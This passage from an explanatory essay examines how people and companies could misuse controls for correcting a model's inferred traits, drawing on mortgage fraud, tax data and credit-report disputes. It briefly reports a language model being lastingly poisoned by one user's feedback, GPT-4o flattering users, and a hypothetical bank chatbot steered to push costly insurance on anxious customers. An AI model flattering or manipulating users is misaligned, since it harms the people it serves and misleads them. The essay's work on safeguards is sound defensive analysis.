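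Their model also covers people who have an honest way to qualify. One applicant can reach a lender's threshold by earning a credential, a loss of 0.6 units to her, or by overstating her assets, a loss of 0.2. Being caught leaves her 2 units worse off than being accepted. With a 5% chance of detection, she would lose 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 units on average by overstating her assets, so she does that. With a 40% chance, she would lose 1.0, so she earns the credential. The photographer might similarly look for a client who pays him monthly.

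The bank could remove the incentive to lie with many checks and a mild penalty or with few checks and a harsh one, but these options affect honest applicants differently. Suppose a check wrongly accuses 2% of the honest people it covers. The table compares how two policies would affect 10,000 honest applicants, where both policies remove the incentive to lie when faking is free.

| Policy | Honest applicants checked | Wrongly accused | Loss for each of them |
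|---|---|---|---|
| 10% checked, €18,000 penalty | 1,000 | 20 | €20,000 |
| 67% checked, €1,000 penalty | 6,667 | 133 | €3,000 |

The total loss is €400,000 either way, but losing €20,000 could ruin a freelancer. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a lender that doesn't bear this harm prefers harsh penalties to more checks, because checking costs it money. Society does better with more checks and milder penalties. They also show that once applicants no longer gain by lying, further checks only hurt honest applicants. A regulator therefore has good reason to cap the penalty instead of letting the bank set it.

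These results assume that people know the chance of being caught and decide whether to lie based on it. Real applicants will often misjudge that chance, and many wouldn't lie even if they were sure to get away with it.

### What mortgages and taxes show

False income claims are well documented in lending. Chicago Booth Review's *How Fraud Fueled the Housing Boom and Increased Poverty* (2015) describes research by Atif Mian and Amir Sufi on two poor areas of Chicago. Between 2002 and 2005, income there grew by 7.7% a year according to mortgage applications, but by 1.9% according to tax returns. Nationally, the two sources moved together from 1991 to 2007, except that in those same four years they had no correlation for loans outside the government-backed market. Borrowers outside that market typically didn't have to meet its stricter credit requirements.

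Mian and Sufi couldn't tell whether the borrowers or the brokers who filled in their forms had lied. A bank that checks only what applicants submit would miss fraud by its own officers, so it should check their corrections too.

Tax data suggest that people report much more accurately when there is independent evidence to check their reports against. From 2014 to 2016, Americans understated their tax by an average of $126 billion a year on income that other parties reported little or not at all, such as sole traders' income, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). For wages and similar income, which employers report and withhold tax from, the figure was $7 billion. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap* puts the misreported share of such income at 1%.

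Part of the difference may come from honest mistakes, since a sole trader's accounts are more complicated than a payslip. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office, notes that the tax authority can't clearly separate deliberate errors from accidental ones. Even so, evidence from a third party is the best-supported safeguard against false corrections. Honest freelancers like the translator will find this evidence hardest to provide, because no employer reports their income, so the bank should accept several kinds of proof, such as tax assessments, contracts or confirmation from a client.

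### Corrections that harm someone else

A false correction can deprive another applicant of a loan. If the bank has money for only 50 loans this month, the photographer's claim may displace the applicant who would have ranked fiftieth. In Estornell and colleagues' version of this problem, a person caught lying loses the place to the next in line. This works only if the bank checks claims before it lends the money.

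Correcting one person's file can also make another person's worse. Suppose the translator once shared an overdraft with a business partner. If he persuades the bank that the whole debt is hers, his value for "high debt" falls and hers rises. This misuse is possible but undocumented. The bank could prevent it by notifying the other person before accepting the change. Notification can be risky, though, since someone who has left a violent partner may not want him to learn that she is applying for a loan. In such cases, a second officer should check the documents instead.

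Entering a false value isn't always misuse. In the dashboard study by Chen and colleagues, one woman got better answers from the chatbot after she set her gender to male, and three other participants noticed more detailed answers with that setting. These users harmed nobody and had found a fault in the model. Requiring proof of gender would only have kept them from working around it.

### When thousands of people dispute a shared record

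US credit reporting shows how people can misuse a correction system that is open to everyone and whose results affect many lenders. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, received more than 150,000 complaints about credit and consumer reports in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. It attributes the increase partly to credit repair firms that use the complaint system as a business tool, social media influencers, AI tools that act for individuals, and new businesses that dispute accurate information to raise people's scores.

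One tactic is "credit washing", in which someone falsely blames a bad debt on identity theft. According to ProSight, a trade association for the financial industry, US law blocks the disputed information until an investigation is complete, and the person's credit score tends to rise in the meantime. Even if the investigation later exposes the lie, the person may already have used the higher score to borrow. Knowingly filing a false identity theft report is a crime, according to official guidance that Space Coast Daily reported in January 2026, but a penalty deters few people who don't expect to be caught.

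Some of the complaints were clearly coordinated. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a post on a fraud analyst's blog, describes an account of identity theft that 5,097 other people from 32 states reused word for word within 309 days. The identical wording shows that the complaints had a common source, but not that every claim was false. If the bank's model misjudged all freelancers, a translators' association might reasonably give its members a standard letter. If the bank receives 500 identical letters, it should check the documents behind a random sample rather than reject them all.

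Many disputes about credit reports are honest. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a consumer group, cites a US Federal Trade Commission study in which one in five consumers had a verified error in their report and one in 20 had a serious one. The credit agencies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with some non-monetary relief, such as a changed record. That figure doesn't measure how much abuse there is, because it would also include false claims that succeeded.

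Safeguards against abuse have burdened honest people. The CFPB now asks anyone creating an online account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and tells people to dispute errors with the credit agency first. In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the National Consumer Law Center objects that the CFPB gave no evidence of widespread abuse and didn't explain how it would distinguish abuse from legitimate complaints.

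ProPublica describes a Colorado accountant whose credit score fell by about 85 points because of her former husband's $240,000 student loan. She sent the credit agencies a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she didn't owe the money. On her fourth attempt, TransUnion replied that it didn't believe the request came from her. The CFPB and a House subcommittee had found that the agencies were dismissing legitimate concerns because their methods for spotting third-party complaints were too broad. Experian, another agency, resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 but under 1% in 2025. Stricter filtering may explain only part of that drop, since the CFPB was cutting back its enforcement over the same period.

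A credit repair firm could also exploit the deadline suggested earlier, after which a disputed "steady income" value becomes "unknown" if the bank hasn't answered. The firm could send more disputes than the bank's staff can answer in ten working days, and its clients' estimates would improve. The bank should therefore apply the deadline only to disputes that come with a relevant document, and have an officer review any application that would pass only because a value had become unknown.

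The danger is greater when a system learns from corrections. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user's feedback could lastingly change a language model for everyone. In the tests, the changes included false financial news and less secure code. This is another reason to require stronger evidence before a correction affects other applicants, even though honest users then wait longer for the bank to fix a common error.

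### When the company misuses the control

A deployer could use the same methods against the people they are meant to help. A bank's chatbot might detect that a customer is anxious about money and steer its replies to make expensive insurance sound reassuring. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users, apparently without anyone intending it. The company traced this partly to training on users' ratings of the model's answers. A company could also use steering to flatter users deliberately, and the hidden limits planned for Claude Fable 5 show that a company may consider steering answers without telling the user.

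A chart of the chatbot's traits is weak protection against misuse. In the study by Karny and colleagues, people who saw such a chart trusted their chatbots somewhat more, although the chatbots were no better. A dishonest deployer might welcome that effect. A better safeguard is to list every steering vector in use, with its purpose and strength, and have an independent reviewer check the list against the running system.

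Displaying inferred traits could also expose or hurt users. Seven of the 19 people in Chen and colleagues' study worried about privacy, and three thought companies might use the information for targeted advertising. A panel that shows "socioeconomic status: low" could easily embarrass someone who shares her screen at work, even if her employer can't see the stored values. A wrong value can hurt too. One participant mentioned a man whose friends tease him for seeming feminine and who then finds that the chatbot takes him for a woman.

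Correcting a value can reveal more about a user than the original guess did. When she changes "middle" to "low", she replaces the company's estimate with something she has told it about herself. The same study raised the concern that a poor person might find it uncomfortable to enter "low" by hand. The panel should therefore stay closed until the user opens it, and it should let her have the model ignore an attribute as well as correct it. Corrections should also be kept out of advertising and personnel files. However, some users will never open the panel and so won't notice a wrong value. Closing the panel also hides the inference only from onlookers, since the model can still use it.

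Some controls may do nothing. In a 2018 study of social media feeds, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied when a feed had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, users often blamed themselves. A company could therefore benefit from a fake control, and its users might not notice.

For a chatbot, the simplest protection is to show the answers with and without the correction side by side. This takes more time and computing power and can still mislead, because a model's description of a person can change while its decisions stay the same. For a loan, the independent reviewer should run the test on past applications and publish how often corrections changed the estimate as intended.

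### Safeguards and the people they burden

The table matches each misuse with the safeguard that seems most useful.

| Misuse | Documented or possible | Main safeguard | Honest people it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about oneself | Documented in mortgages | Evidence from a third party | Freelancers and people with new or informal income |
| Organised false disputes | Documented in credit reports | Sample checks before shared records change | People who use a standard letter or a helper |
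| Moving a debt to someone else | Possible | Notice to the other person, or second review | Anyone who needs a quick answer or has left a violent partner |
| Steering a language model towards harmful output | Possible, and tests show harmful side effects | Fixed list of concepts, bounded strength and an output check | People with an unlisted concept or an unusual request |
| Flattery or persuasion by the deployer | Flattery documented through training, possible through steering | A readable log and an independent reviewer | Users who have to deal with more notices |
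| Exposing inferred traits | Possible, and users worry about it | A panel that stays closed until the user opens it | People who wouldn't think to look |
| A control that does nothing | Effect shown in an experiment | Side-by-side answers and an outside test | Users who wait longer for answers |

If users can adjust only a fixed list of concepts, the deployer can test every one beforehand, which isn't feasible if they can search through thousands. But people need a way to request missing concepts. Limits on how strongly users can adjust a concept make sense for language models, where strong steering damages the text, but they should cover the combined effect of all the controls. These limits don't help against false facts, because an ordinary "yes" is enough to get the photographer his loan.

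Checks on the output can catch what the other limits miss. Steering can weaken a language model's safety training even when nobody intends it, so the deployer should apply its usual safety filter to every steered answer. A bank could also flag combinations that look implausible, such as a steady income with three months of no payments. The translator's application might trigger that rule, so a flag should lead to a request for documents instead of a refusal.

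A second reviewer helps only if that person has time to check the corrections. ProPublica reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes that covered 38 million items. If they had handled every item by hand and worked 1,700 hours a year, they would have had less than half a minute for each. TransUnion says it has since added staff. The bank should therefore reserve second reviews for corrections that change a decision, affect another person or come from an officer who gains from the loan.

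Logs let the translator see who changed her values and why, and object if someone changed them without her knowledge. Because the logs contain sensitive information, the bank should require a secure login and keep other applicants' details out. If an applicant shares a phone or an email account, other people may still see her log. A detailed log can also show a dishonest applicant which claims the bank checks, so the log should record that a check took place without revealing the rule that triggered it.

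Undoing a correction limits the damage when other safeguards fail, but it often comes too late for a loan. If the bank learns after a month that the photographer's tax returns were false, it can undo the correction, but he may already have spent the money. If a correction was mistaken but honest, the bank shouldn't demand immediate repayment, because the applicant relied on a decision the bank had approved. It could correct the value for later applications and leave the existing loan as it is.

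It isn't clear that anyone has tested whether a fixed list, a limit on strength, a second reviewer or a readable log reduces misuse of concept controls. The evidence on independent documents comes from taxes and mortgages, and the results on checks and penalties are mostly theoretical. Before a bank opens the control to applicants, it can run a small test by having staff submit 50 false claims with convincing documents and 50 true claims from people with unusual incomes, without telling the officers which are which. If the safeguards stop 45 of the false claims but also 20 of the true ones, the bank should accept more kinds of evidence and repeat the test before launch.
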